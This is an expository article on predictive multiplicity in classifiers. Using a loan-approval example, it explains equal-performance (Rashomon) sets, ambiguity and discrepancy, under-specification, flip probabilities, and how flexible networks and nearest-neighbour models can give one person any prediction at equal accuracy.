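# Under-specified model families and arbitrary individual predictions in flexible classifiers

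## Model families and equally accurate models

A classifier is a rule that takes a description of a case and returns one of a few labels, such as approve or refuse for a loan application. Organisations that build classifiers by machine learning usually pick one for its average accuracy. For most tasks, many classifiers are equally accurate but give some people different answers. How many there are and how much they disagree depend on which classifiers one counts. If the criteria for inclusion are loose enough, then for almost any person and any answer, there is an equally accurate classifier that gives that person that answer. This matters to people who contest automated decisions and to auditors who check them, since both may argue from what another equally accurate classifier would have decided.

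The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to the abundance of equally good models in 2001. He named it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Most work on how it affects individuals is much more recent. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) searched the literature up to the end of 2024 and found 80 papers that treat the subject in depth. About a third study conflicting predictions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

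### A lender and 100 past applicants

Suppose a lender wants software to approve or refuse loan applications. Each application is a row of numbers, such as income, existing debt and years in the current job. The lender has records of several thousand old loans and knows which borrowers repaid. A learning algorithm uses these records, the training data, to find a rule that fits the recorded outcomes. This rule is the classifier. The lender leaves another 100 past borrowers, 50 who repaid and 50 who defaulted, out of the training data. They form the validation set (many papers say test set or held-out data). Accuracy is the share of these 100 that the classifier gets right, and it gives some idea of how the classifier will do with new applicants.

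The rule can take many forms, one of which is a deep neural network. The network's first layer multiplies the applicant's numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative totals to zero. It passes the results to another layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces a score, and the lender approves anyone above a threshold. Training starts from random weights and gradually changes them until the scores fit the recorded outcomes.

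A k-nearest-neighbours classifier stores the training data and has no weights to adjust. It finds the k past applicants whose numbers are closest to the new applicant's and predicts the majority outcome. If k is 15 and nine of them repaid, it approves the new applicant.

### Which models count as equally accurate

The model family, F, is the set of classifiers admissible for the task. Its description fixes the type of model, the settings, the training data and the training procedure. *Cross-model Fairness* (Sokol, Kull and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of decision trees, which sort cases by a chain of yes-or-no questions, with a maximum depth of seven levels. A family can also include steps before and after the model, such as rescaling incomes. Even a narrow description usually covers more than one classifier, because training the same network twice on the same data, from different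 random weights, produces different classifiers.

The equal-performance set is the part of the family that scores the same on the validation set. Write acc(f) for the accuracy of a classifier f, and a for the accuracy of the model the lender has deployed. In the strict version the set is

F(a) = { f in F : acc(f) = a }.

If the deployed model gets 98 of the 100 applicants right, F(a) contains every member of the family that makes exactly two mistakes. The relaxed version allows a tolerance ε on either side:

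F(a, ε) = { f in F : a − ε ≤ acc(f) ≤ a + ε }.

A model in this set is a rival model for a person if it gives that person a different prediction from the deployed model. Two decision trees that test features in a different order but give everyone the same predictions are not rivals.

With 100 applicants, accuracy moves in steps of one percentage point, so a tolerance of half a point changes nothing. On a large validation set, requiring exactly equal accuracy is too strict to be useful. Sokol and colleagues examined models that others had already trained on Adult, a public data set for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. With 4,885 validation cases, the models fell into 185 distinct levels of accuracy. Rounding accuracy to two decimal places merged these into 9, but it also grouped more varied models together. The largest share of people on whom models at the same level disagreed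 rose from roughly 25% to roughly 50%.

The choice of tolerance therefore matters a good deal, and no formula determines it. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) leaves the choice to the application. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) sets the tolerance at the smallest difference between two error rates that is statistically significant at the 5% level, so more validation data means a narrower tolerance. The lender's 100 applicants are too few for fine distinctions, since two errors in 100 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

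Researchers usually call the equal-performance set the Rashomon set. Ganesh and colleagues also list the names "set of good models", "set of competing models" and "ε-level set". They broaden the definition so that two models belong together only if they are close on every measure the developer has chosen, each with its own tolerance. The lender might require accuracy within one point and an approval rate within two. Their definition compares models in pairs, which leaves a small ambiguity about which models belong together. With a tolerance of one point, a 97% model matches both a 96% model and a 98% model, but those two do not match each other. Comparing every model with one fixed reference, as the formula above does with the deployed model, removes the ambiguity.

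### The same errors on different people

An accuracy of 98% leaves open what the two mistakes are and who bears them. A confusion table, which sorts decisions by outcome, answers only the question of what they are. Model A refuses one applicant who repaid and approves one who defaulted:

| Model A | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 49 | 1 |
| Refused | 1 | 49 |

Models B and C each refuse two applicants who repaid, and they share a single table:

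| Model B, and also model C | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 48 | 0 |
| Refused | 2 | 50 |

Recall, here the share of repayers whom a model approves, distinguishes A from the others where accuracy does not. It is 98% for A and 96% for B and C. But suppose B wrongly refuses applicants 17 and 31, while C wrongly refuses applicants 17 and 44. Applicant 31 gets a loan from C but not from B, and this difference does not appear in any measure computed from the table. Sokol and colleagues give a parole example in which two models have identical confusion tables, but whether one borderline prisoner is released depends on which model is used.

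The problem remains even when models score perfectly on the validation data. In another of their examples, three straight-line classifiers get every validation case right but disagree in the gaps between the cases, where a future applicant may well fall.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun introduced two measures of this disagreement in 2020, and later papers have largely kept them. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one other model in the equal-performance set. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that change when a single other model from that set replaces the deployed one. The table below shows a deployed model, three others with equal validation accuracy, and five new applicants. Both measures can be calculated before anyone knows whether these applicants will repay.

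| Applicant | Deployed | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| Ben | refuse | approve | refuse | approve |
| Carla | approve | approve | refuse | approve |
| Dev | refuse | refuse | approve | refuse |
| Eve | refuse | refuse | refuse | approve |

Only Ana gets the same answer from every model, so ambiguity is four in five, or 80%. Replacing the deployed model with model 1 changes one decision, and replacing it with model 2 or model 3 changes two, so discrepancy is 40%. Ambiguity can be much higher because it pools the disagreements of all the models, while discrepancy measures the effect of a single swap that the lender could make. Switching to model 2, for example, would give Dev a loan and deny Carla hers. Some papers, including one by Sokol and colleagues, compare every pair of models instead of starting from the deployed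 one. By that count, discrepancy here would be 80%, since models 2 and 3 disagree about everyone but Ana.

Adding models to the set can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so the ambiguity measured on a sample of models is a lower bound. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, compared a sample with the full set, using small decision trees and a data set on criminal reoffending. For these trees, an algorithm can list every good model. The full list of more than two million trees gave an ambiguity of 52%, and a sample of 500 gave 48%. The two figures are close, but few model families allow such a check.

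Ambiguity also doesn't distinguish a person on whom one model in thousands disagrees from a person on whom the models split evenly. To separate these cases, Frohnapfel and colleagues use a conflict ratio, the share of models that give a person the minority prediction. It ranges from 0 to 0.5. Ben's ratio is 0.5, Ana's is 0, and the other three people each have a ratio of 0.25. If we count only people whose ratio exceeds 0.25, the table's 80% falls to 20%.

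They used the ratio to examine a contestable part of the family's description, the fixed training data. In their artificial data, the outcomes of half the test cases were coin tosses, so a faithful collection of good models should split evenly on those cases. Ten thousand decision trees trained on the same 8,000 cases agreed too often on the coin tosses. Two hundred trees came much closer to an even split when each was trained on its own random draw of 800 of the 8,000 cases. Ganesh and colleagues also object to the habit of holding the data fixed, because collecting and cleaning data involves choices that could have gone otherwise. A lender that includes its exact training data in the description of F will tend to find fewer rival models than one that lets the data vary, even if both have the same applicants and use the same type of model.

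Neither count captures differences in why models make the same decision. Two models might both approve Ana, one because of her income and the other because of her clean record. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity and measures it separately from ambiguity.

### Two senses of under-specification

Researchers use "under-specified" to describe both model families and training pipelines. A training pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model.

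D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline under-specified when it could return many predictors with about the same error on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions fit. This causes problems when the model is used elsewhere. Two of the lender's networks may both score 98% on past applicants, though one relies on income and the other on postcode. If income and postcode were correlated among those applicants, the lender cannot tell the networks apart by their validation results. In a new town without that correlation, the networks will treat people differently. D'Amour and colleagues found divergence of this general kind in image, language and medical systems.

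Sokol and colleagues, who base a definition of fairness on equal-performance sets, call a model family under-specified when its description of admissible models is too loose. This looseness makes comparisons with other models uninformative. Suppose the lender's description is "any neural network with 98% validation accuracy". Because it sets no condition on how the weights are produced, it covers a network that somebody has adjusted to refuse one particular applicant and treat everyone else as before. Nobody would defend that network, but it fits the description as well as the deployed one does.

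The two ideas coincide when the family is defined as every model this pipeline can return from this data. The competing models are then ones that ordinary training could have produced, and any disagreement among them comes from the pipeline. Under other definitions, a loosely specified family and a pipeline with varying results can each occur without the other. For example, a k-nearest-neighbours classifier has no random start, so the pipeline returns the same classifier every time if the data, k and the distance measure are fixed. Yet "nearest neighbours with any k and any choice of training data" is a very loose family. Conversely, a lender can specify a network in detail, including the size of each layer and the length of each training step, and still get a different network from every random start.

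Uncertainty about a case is separate from both. It concerns how confident a prediction is, whereas a rival model is a second model that decides the other way. Suppose about half of all people with exactly Ben's file repay. Every good model may then put his chance of repaying at just under 50%, and if the threshold is 50%, they all refuse him. His case is about as uncertain as possible, but he has no rival model. Alternatively, the deployed network may confidently refuse him, giving him a 5% chance, while an equally accurate one confidently approves him, giving him 95%.

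Ganesh and colleagues put the difference in a formula. Uncertainty about a person x is the entropy (a measure of how spread out a probability is) of the average prediction over all possible models, each with a weight for how plausible the training data make it:

U(x) = H( average of p(y | x, θ) over all models θ ).

Their version of multiplicity, M(x), is the same expression averaged only over the equal-performance set. M(x) still includes plain noise, so it is high when every model gives Ben a probability near 50%, even though no decision changes between models. Ambiguity and discrepancy count changed decisions, so both would be zero for him.

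Frohnapfel and colleagues note that the two approaches flag the same people in some settings, such as when the uncertainty comes from noise in the data and the type of model suits the problem. They do not generally expect agreement, because even calibrated models, whose stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, can conflict about individuals. A lender that uses confidence scores also still has to describe its model family. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares linear and quadratic classifiers on one small data set and finds that the amount of uncertainty depends on how flexible the assumed type of model is.

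## How a flexible family can give one person any prediction at the same accuracy

The lender's loose description let in a network that somebody had adjusted to refuse one particular applicant. Such a network exists for almost any applicant, and the reason has little to do with neural networks as such. It follows from four premises:

1. The family can fit any labels on the people concerned. However one assigns approvals and refusals to them, some member of the family reproduces that labelling.
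2. Accuracy is an average over a finite list of people, and each person on the list counts the same.
3. The required accuracy leaves room for some errors.
4. Nothing else restricts membership. Any member of the family that reaches the required accuracy belongs to the equal-performance set.

On n validation applicants, a model with accuracy (n − k)/n makes exactly k errors, where k is at least 1 and less than n. Applicant 60 defaulted, so approving her is an error. A labelling that approves her and is wrong about k − 1 other applicants has the same accuracy as one that refuses her and is wrong about k others. The family contains a model for each labelling, and no further test excludes either model, so both belong to the equal-performance set. The same argument works for any other applicant.

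Sokol and colleagues conclude that in an expressive, loosely specified model family, any two people's predictions can be swapped without changing accuracy, wherever those people lie in the data. They consider this easy with deep networks, but a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 also allows it. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) prove a similar existence result for sufficiently flexible models in general, and their tests on four data sets support it.

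### Removing one premise at a time

A flexible model can give one person a different prediction from everyone who resembles her. Suppose instead that the lender can choose only an income cut-off. To refuse an applicant with a high income, the lender must also refuse everyone who earns less, and will then make more errors than allowed. Applicants with incomes near the cut-off can still get either answer, because moving the cut-off past them changes few other decisions.

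An unweighted average counts every error equally, so a model can trade one error for another and keep the same score. If the lender weights each error by the size of the loan, a mistake on a $3,000 loan no longer offsets one on a $300,000 mortgage, and the trade changes the score. Accuracy is also measured only on a finite list of people, so nobody checks the predictions in the gaps between them. If the lender could measure accuracy over the whole population of possible applicants, a model could still single out one person, because she would have almost no effect on the average. But changes to its predictions across a whole region would count toward the score if the region had people in it.

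If the lender allows no errors on the validation set, every acceptable classifier gives each validation applicant the label that matches the recorded outcome, so ambiguity on that set is zero. Predictions for everyone else can still vary, and far more than with the three straight-line classifiers mentioned earlier. A flexible family contains some classifiers with perfect validation accuracy that approve a new applicant and others that refuse him, unless his file is identical to one in the validation set.

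The argument assumes that a model has to pass no test besides accuracy, and this is the assumption a lender can most easily change. The lender might require that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. A model that refuses one applicant must then also refuse anyone with a lower income and an otherwise identical file. Or the lender might accept only networks produced by a stated training run. Whether a rival model exists then depends on what training produces, and only experiments can determine that.

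### Counting the labellings

Suppose the lender requires 95% accuracy on its 100 validation applicants, so that a model must make exactly five errors. Each choice of five people to be wrong about gives one labelling, and the number of choices is

C(100, 5) = 100! / (5! · 95!) = 75,287,520.

A model that is 95% accurate on 100 applicants gets five of them wrong, and there are C(100, 5) = 75,287,520 possible sets of five. A fully flexible family has a model for each set. Applicant 60 is in C(99, 4) = 3,764,376 of these sets, or 5%, and so is every other applicant. At the 98% accuracy of the earlier examples, a model makes two errors, so there are 4,950 possible sets, and each applicant is in 2% of them.

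Ambiguity is 100% whichever labelling the lender deploys. For each of the 100 people, some other labelling reverses the prediction, whether it was one of the 95 correct ones or one of the five errors. Discrepancy is only 10%, because a single replacement can change at most ten predictions, by correcting the five old errors and making five new ones.

Twenty models, rather than 75 million, are enough for full ambiguity. If the applicants form 20 groups of five and each model is wrong only about a different group, every applicant has one model that is wrong about them and 19 that are right. Ambiguity is therefore 100%, but discrepancy stays at 10% because any two models differ on exactly ten people.

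Requiring every model to have the same confusion table doesn't help much. Suppose 50 of the applicants repaid and 50 defaulted, and every model must wrongly refuse three repayers and wrongly approve two defaulters. That leaves C(50, 3) × C(50, 2) = 24,010,000 possible labellings. Any given repayer is misclassified in 6% of them and any given defaulter in 4%, so ambiguity is still 100%. The table fixes the predictions for a group only if one of that group's cells is zero. For example, if no model may approve a defaulter, every model must refuse all 50 defaulters.

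### Why two models cannot differ by much

The limit of ten people is a case of a general bound. Let f and g be two models with the same error rate e. When they disagree about a person, at least one of them is wrong. Each model is wrong about a share e of the list, so they can disagree about at most 2e of it. With only two labels, they disagree about exactly 2e − 2b of the list, where b is the share that both models get wrong. Disagreement reaches 2e when the models have no errors in common.

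Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) prove in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* that if a deployed model has error rate e and a competing model's error rate is at most e + ε, the two disagree on at most a fraction 2e + ε of cases. The bound therefore allows more disagreement when the deployed model is less accurate.

They also give an example that reaches the limit. A hundred points sit on the corners of a square, 25 to a corner, and the labels alternate from one corner to the next. No straight line can separate the two labels, and even the best lines get one corner wrong, so e is 25%. There are four such lines, each wrong on a different corner. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, and ambiguity is 100%. Flexibility guarantees full ambiguity once some errors are allowed, but a family as rigid as straight lines can also reach it if it fits the data badly.

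The gap between the two measures is smaller on real data but still wide. Marx and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants, to predict reoffending. Among models within one percentage point of the best accuracy, ambiguity was 44%, while a single replacement changed at most just over 17% of predictions.

Which of the two measures matters depends on what the lender plans to do. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) considers a policy of making no prediction for anyone on whom a competing model disagrees, so ambiguity is the share of people who get no prediction. Under this policy, the lender in the counting example would not decide any applications, even though switching to any other model would change at most ten decisions.

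The bound applies only to the people used to measure e. Two networks that each make five errors on the validation list may disagree about far more than 10% of new applicants if their error rates are higher on those applicants.

### Building the network

That a network can fit any labels is easy to assert, and a short construction makes it concrete. Suppose the lender's network computes a score from a file x of d numbers, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and approves anyone with a score above 0. Ben, a new applicant with file x₀, has a score of −2. Add this term to the score:

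A · ReLU(1 − ‖x − x₀‖₁ / r).

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The distance ‖x − x₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two files' features. At Ben's file the distance is 0, so the term equals A. The term shrinks linearly as the distance grows and is zero at distance r and beyond.

Ordinary network units can compute this. An absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), so two units per feature, 2d in all, supply the distance. One more unit in the next layer divides the distance by r, subtracts the result from 1 and applies ReLU. The last layer multiplies that unit's output by A and adds it to the score. This makes 2d + 1 extra hidden units, or 41 for a file of 20 numbers, and all the old weights stay as they were. (If the network has more than two hidden layers, each further layer needs one unit to pass the value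 along.)

With A = 5 and r = 0.05, Ben's score rises from −2 to 3, and the lender approves him. The table shows what happens to people with similar files, assuming the original network also gives them −2.

| Distance from Ben's file | Added to the score | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | approve |
| 0.01 | 4 | 2 | approve |
| 0.02 | 3 | 1 | approve |
| 0.03 | 2 | 0 | refuse |
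| 0.04 | 1 | −1 | refuse |
| 0.05 or more | 0 | −2 | refuse |

Decisions change only for people at a distance of less than 0.03 from Ben. If the income scale runs from 0 to $100,000, someone who matches Ben in everything else would be affected only if their income were within $3,000 of his. Differences in other features add to the distance, so with 20 features few people will ever be that close. The same method can refuse someone the network approves if A is negative and larger in size than that person's score.

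The term cannot separate Ben from someone with the same file, and neither can any classifier whose output depends only on the file. People can easily share a file when it consists of a few broad categories, such as age band and type of job. The argument then applies to everyone with that file at once, and changing their prediction may add or remove several errors.

Repeating the construction for each person, with radii small enough that the terms don't overlap, fits any labels on any finite list of distinct files, which is the flexibility premise. For 100 applicants with 20 features, this takes at most 4,100 extra units, so the family must include networks of that size. The family "any neural network" includes them, but a family defined with fixed layer sizes may not.

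### Restoring the accuracy

Ben is not in the validation set. If nobody in that set is within 0.05 of his file, changing the network's prediction for him leaves its validation accuracy the same. For someone who is in the set, changing the prediction adds or removes one error, so a second change has to offset it to keep the accuracy the same.

Applicant 60 defaulted, and the deployed network, which makes five errors, correctly refuses her. Adding a term centred on her file gets her approved, which raises the number of errors to six and lowers accuracy to 94%. Applicant 31 repaid, but the network wrongly refuses him. Adding a second term, centred on his file, corrects this and brings the network back to five errors and 95% accuracy. Swapping applicant 31 for applicant 60 among the errors requires 82 extra units in all.

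This swap keeps accuracy the same but changes the confusion table, since the network now approves one more defaulter and refuses one fewer repayer. Correcting an error of the same kind instead would preserve the table too. For example, if the network also approves applicant 72, who defaulted, adding a negative term at his file makes the network refuse him, and every measure computed from the table stays the same. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the second change isn't needed, because one extra error among 100 people is within that tolerance.

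Compensation can also harm someone. Suppose the network wrongly refuses an applicant who would repay, and adding a term gets her approved. The number of errors falls from five to four, so the improved network meets a requirement of exactly 95% accuracy only if it also makes a new mistake about someone else.

Models B and C in the earlier example differ by such a swap, of applicant 31 for applicant 44. The construction also lets one choose in advance whose predictions change, but it doesn't show that training ever produces such a network.

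### Putting a price on each flip

In the counting example, each person is misclassified in 5% of the labellings, whether their credit file is spotless or borderline, because accuracy measured against recorded outcomes counts every error equally. Misclassifying someone who was almost certain to repay lowers accuracy by one percentage point, the same as misclassifying someone who had an even chance of repaying.

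Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, use the underlying probabilities to weight each error separately. They study the largest possible equal-performance set for N people. They count any labelling of those people as a model, with no limits on type or smoothness, so there are 2^N models. Person i has a true probability pᵢ of the outcome, say repaying. The reference model predicts repayment whenever pᵢ is above one half, and no rule based on the same information has a higher expected accuracy.

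A model flips a person if it departs from the reference model's prediction. The reference is right about person i with probability max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ), and the opposite prediction is right with the remaining probability. The difference between the two is the price of the flip, which they call the weight:

wᵢ = |2pᵢ − 1|.

Someone with a 52% chance of repaying has a weight of 0.04, and someone with a 95% chance has a weight of 0.90. A model belongs to the set with tolerance ε if the weights of everyone whose prediction it flips add up to no more than Nε. For 1,000 people and a tolerance of two percentage points, the limit is 20. That allows 500 flips at a weight of 0.04, or 22 at a weight of 0.90.

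The flip probability of a person is the share of models in the set that flip that person. Dai and colleagues prove that for large N it approaches

q(w) = 1 / (1 + exp(C · w)).

The constant C is the same for everyone in a data set. One finds it by solving

(1/N) · Σ wᵢ / (1 + exp(C · wᵢ)) = ε.

The left side is the accuracy that an average member of the set loses. It equals the whole tolerance because labellings that lose nearly that much accuracy vastly outnumber those that lose less.

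People with near-even odds flip most often because their flips use the least budget. If a model in the set flips Ana, the same model without her flip is also in the set, because undoing a flip uses less of the budget. But adding her flip to a model can exceed the budget, and this happens more often the larger her weight is. Her flip probability therefore cannot exceed 50%, and it reaches 50% only if her weight is zero.

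The exponential comes from an exchange argument. Suppose Ben's weight and Carla's weight add up to Dev's. Flipping Ben and Carla but not Dev then adds the same total weight as flipping Dev alone, so the two patterns are equally common in the set. With many people, the flips become nearly independent, so Dev's odds of being flipped are Ben's odds times Carla's. Since the odds multiply when the weights add, they must be exponential in the weight.

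The next table shows the formula's results for a very large data set with weights spread evenly between 0 and 1. C is about 28.7 for the smaller tolerance and 6.4 for the larger.

| Chance of repaying | Weight | Flip probability, tolerance 0.1 points | Flip probability, tolerance 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 5% | 35% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.3% | 22% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.001% | 7% |
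| 90% | 0.8 | below 0.001% | 0.6% |

The theorem assumes that N is large, that the weights have a continuous distribution covering the whole range from 0 to 1, and that the tolerance is less than half the average weight. With a larger tolerance, a model that tossed a coin for each person would typically stay within the tolerance, and every flip probability would approach 50%. These assumptions can fail when a data set is very small, has only a few categorical features, or consists mostly of people with nearly even odds.

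Nobody knows the true probabilities for real data, so Dai and colleagues estimated them with logistic regression, scoring each person with a model that had not been trained on that person's data. They found no notable differences when they repeated the work with boosted decision trees. They used Adult and two other public data sets, German Credit (predicting who is a high credit risk) and Heritage Health (predicting who will spend time in hospital that year). For comparison, they sampled ordinary linear models and kept those within the tolerance.

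| Data set | People | Average flip probability, tolerance 2 points | Share of the tolerance that linear models used |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 12% | about 40% |
| Adult | 46,443 | 7% | about 15% |
| Heritage Health | 184,308 | 5% | about 2% |

Flips are several times more common than a two-point loss of accuracy might suggest, because most of them reduce accuracy only slightly. In German Credit, with the tolerance at 0.1 points, people with probabilities below 0.4 or above 0.6 almost never flip. At two points, flips occur at probabilities anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Raising the tolerance from half a point to two points also expands the set of models from about 5 × 10⁶⁵ to 6 × 10¹¹⁹.

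German Credit has the highest average flip probability, yet the prediction for a person with a given probability is much less likely to flip there than in the other two data sets. This is probably because German Credit has more people near even odds. Its average weight is 0.50, against 0.74 in Heritage Health. Low-weight flips use most of the budget, leaving little for people with clear-cut cases.

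Flip rates differ between groups for the same reason. In German Credit, at a tolerance of 0.4 points, women's predictions flip in 6.2% of cases and men's in 5.1%, since more women are near even odds. In Adult, men's predictions flip more often. The order can reverse as the tolerance grows. Dai and colleagues give the example of two equally large groups. Everyone in group A has a probability of 0.6, while half of group B have 0.51 and the other half 0.99. At a tolerance of 0.1 points, group B is 32% more likely to flip than group A, because flipping the people at 0.51 uses most of the tolerance. At two points, group B is 14% less likely to flip.

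The existence argument still holds. Flipping one person's prediction lowers the number of correct predictions by at most 1, so with 1,000 people a tolerance of 0.1 points allows any single flip, and ambiguity relative to the reference model is 100%. The flip probability, much like the conflict ratio, adds a measure of degree, because it shows what share of the models flip a given person. In the evenly spread example with a two-point tolerance, half the models flip a person with even odds of repaying, and roughly one in 160 flips a person with a 90% chance of repaying.

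The grade depends on counting every labelling once, but developers don't choose models that way. The linear models in the table stayed much closer to the reference than a typical labelling does, especially in the two larger data sets. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that some of their models may be hard or impossible to reach through ordinary training, and that a search within one type of model may flip the predictions for different people. They correctly reply that a lender could reach any labelling by adding randomness to its decisions. But the lender could then approve one of two applicants with identical files and refuse the other, which the adjusted network cannot do. A lender would find that unequal treatment hard to defend.

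## Nearest-neighbour classifiers with one neighbour and with many

Singling out Ben took 41 extra units in the lender's network, but it takes only one altered record in a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1. This classifier gives each applicant the outcome of the past borrower with the closest file. Each training record is therefore the only one that determines the prediction for files closer to it than to any other record, a region called its Voronoi cell. If the lender changes a record's label from "repaid" to "defaulted", everyone in its cell gets a refusal instead of an approval, and predictions outside the cell stay the same.

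### One error that can fall on anyone

Sokol and colleagues illustrate the problem with a k = 1 classifier that makes one error and is 99% accurate. They note that someone who manipulates the training data can give any person any prediction. We can reconstruct the example with the lender's 100 validation applicants. Suppose the classifier gets all 100 right, and each applicant has a different nearest record. Relabelling the record nearest to applicant 60 makes the classifier wrong about her and doesn't change the other 99 decisions. Doing the same for each applicant produces 100 classifiers, all 99% accurate and each wrong about a different person. Ambiguity is 100%, and discrepancy is 2% because any two of these classifiers disagree about exactly two people.

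If two applicants share a nearest record, relabelling that record reverses both decisions. If their files differ, the lender can separate the two applicants by adding a record identical to one applicant's file.

Ordinary noise has a similar effect without any manipulation. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives an example in which, in the lender's terms, every applicant has a 90% chance of repaying, whatever their features. The best rule approves everyone and is wrong 10% of the time. A k = 1 classifier copies the outcome of one past borrower, so it refuses about 10% of applicants. It wrongly approves about 9% of applicants (0.9 × 0.1) and wrongly refuses another 9% (0.1 × 0.9), so its error rate is about 18%, however many records it has.

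Two k = 1 classifiers built from separate samples of past borrowers have the same expected accuracy but make different decisions for about 18% of applicants. With 22 such classifiers, about 90% of applicants would get a refusal from at least one. If k is 43, a classifier refuses an applicant only when at least 22 of the 43 nearest records belong to defaulters, and the chance of that is about one in 80 billion.

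### Forty-three votes

Sokol and colleagues suggest restricting the settings, and give k ≥ 42 as an example. An odd k avoids tied votes, so take k = 43. If all 43 of Ben's neighbours repaid, changing 21 of their labels still leaves him with a majority of 22 to 21. It takes 22 changes to get him refused. Applicants with divided neighbours have less protection:

| Neighbours who repaid | Neighbours who defaulted | Labels that must change to reverse the approval |
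|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0 | 22 |
| 33 | 10 | 12 |
| 25 | 18 | 4 |
| 22 | 21 | 1 |

A borderline applicant can thus still lose a loan because of one label, but an applicant with a clear-cut case cannot.

The changed labels also count in other people's votes. Suppose income is the only feature, the lender has one record for every $1,000 of income, and all these borrowers repaid. Ben earns $50,000, so his 43 neighbours earn between $29,000 and $71,000. If the 22 records from $39,000 to $60,000 are relabelled as defaults, the classifier refuses Ben and everyone else who earns between $38,500 and $60,500. If the 100 validation applicants have incomes spread evenly up to $100,000 and all of them repaid, accuracy falls by about 22 points. With k = 1, relabelling one record would change predictions only for incomes between $49,500 and $50,500.

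A careful manipulator can avoid most of this damage by relabelling the 11 neighbours with the lowest incomes and the 11 with the highest among Ben's 43. This still turns the vote against him, 22 to 21. Someone who earns $51,000 has only 21 of the relabelled records among their neighbours, so they are still approved by one vote. Only people within $500 of Ben's income get a different decision. The effect is this narrow because every other record in the example shows a repayment. If there were a few real defaults nearby, some of the people approved by one vote would be refused.

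The restriction on k therefore makes targeting one person harder but does not rule it out. If the manipulator may also invent records, no restriction on k can prevent it. *Random Voronoi Networks* (Verma, Mateo-Bernardó and colleagues, 2026) repeats a known argument that, for any k, one can produce any pattern of predictions for a finite list of people by placing labelled records arbitrarily close to each of them. With k = 43, this takes at most 43 invented records per person.

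Raising k much further causes the opposite problem. If k equals the number of training records, every applicant has the same neighbours and gets the majority label. Suppose 2,100 of the lender's 4,001 records show a repayment. The classifier then approves everyone, but changing 100 of those repayments to defaults would make it refuse everyone. These are the only two possible classifiers. On the lender's validation set, with 50 repayers and 50 defaulters, both are 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing. Because they are equally accurate, each is a rival of the other for every applicant. Ambiguity and discrepancy are therefore both 100%, even though the family has only two members.

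A sensible k depends on the amount of data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf cite Charles Stone's 1977 theorem that the error rate of nearest neighbours approaches the lowest possible one if k grows without limit while k divided by the number of records shrinks to zero. Forty-three neighbours are about 1% of 4,001 records. In a data set of 52 records, they would be most of the data, and any two applicants would share at least 34 of their 43 neighbours.

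### What the lender leaves open

The k = 1 example conflicts with the definition it is meant to illustrate. Sokol and colleagues define a model family as the classifiers that one algorithm produces from a fixed data set, but their example relies on changing the data. If the records, the distance measure and k are fixed, there is only one classifier, so ambiguity is zero even at k = 1. That classifier may still be poor, because one mistaken record can decide an applicant's case.

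Leaving one setting open at a time shows how much each lets the predictions vary. If only k is open, 4,001 records allow 2,001 odd values, and therefore at most 2,001 classifiers. The 100 validation applicants can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰, so these classifiers can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings. Some applicants will still get different answers depending on k. For example, someone whose nearest neighbour defaulted and whose next 42 all repaid is refused at k = 1 and approved at k = 43.

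Leaving the distance measure unspecified allows more variation in predictions, because the lender can weight income heavily in one version and existing debt in another, so different past borrowers count as near. But if past borrower A differs from Ben more than past borrower B does on every feature, A is farther from Ben under any choice of positive weights.

Leaving the training data open gives predictions by far the most room to vary, and some variation in the data is legitimate. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, hold the learning algorithm fixed and consider every data set that could plausibly have been collected. In one of their examples, a company suspects that it has underpaid women by up to $10,000, so it considers every data set in which women's salaries are higher by up to that amount. It could equally say that it has overpaid men and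 lower their salaries, which gives a different set of models. They conclude that any such description is a normative judgement.

Routine data preparation can also change individual predictions. Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025), in *Data as a Lever*, studied ways of filling in missing values in a data set for predicting income. The share of people with conflicting predictions ranged from 14% to 24%, depending on the method. A description that leaves "the training data" open allows a lender to choose among several defensible ways of filling in a missing income, but it also allows the lender to relabel the borrower most similar to applicant 60 in order to refuse her, which the lender could not defend.

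### Straight lines and trees

A linear classifier adds up weighted features and approves anyone whose total exceeds a threshold. If Ben's file is the average of Carla's and Dev's, his total is the average of theirs, so a classifier that approves both of them must approve him. The same holds for anyone whose file is a weighted average of other people's files. But a linear classifier can refuse a person at the edge of the data while approving everyone else. With more features, a person can be extreme in more directions, so among 100 applicants with 20 features each, most may be at the edge.

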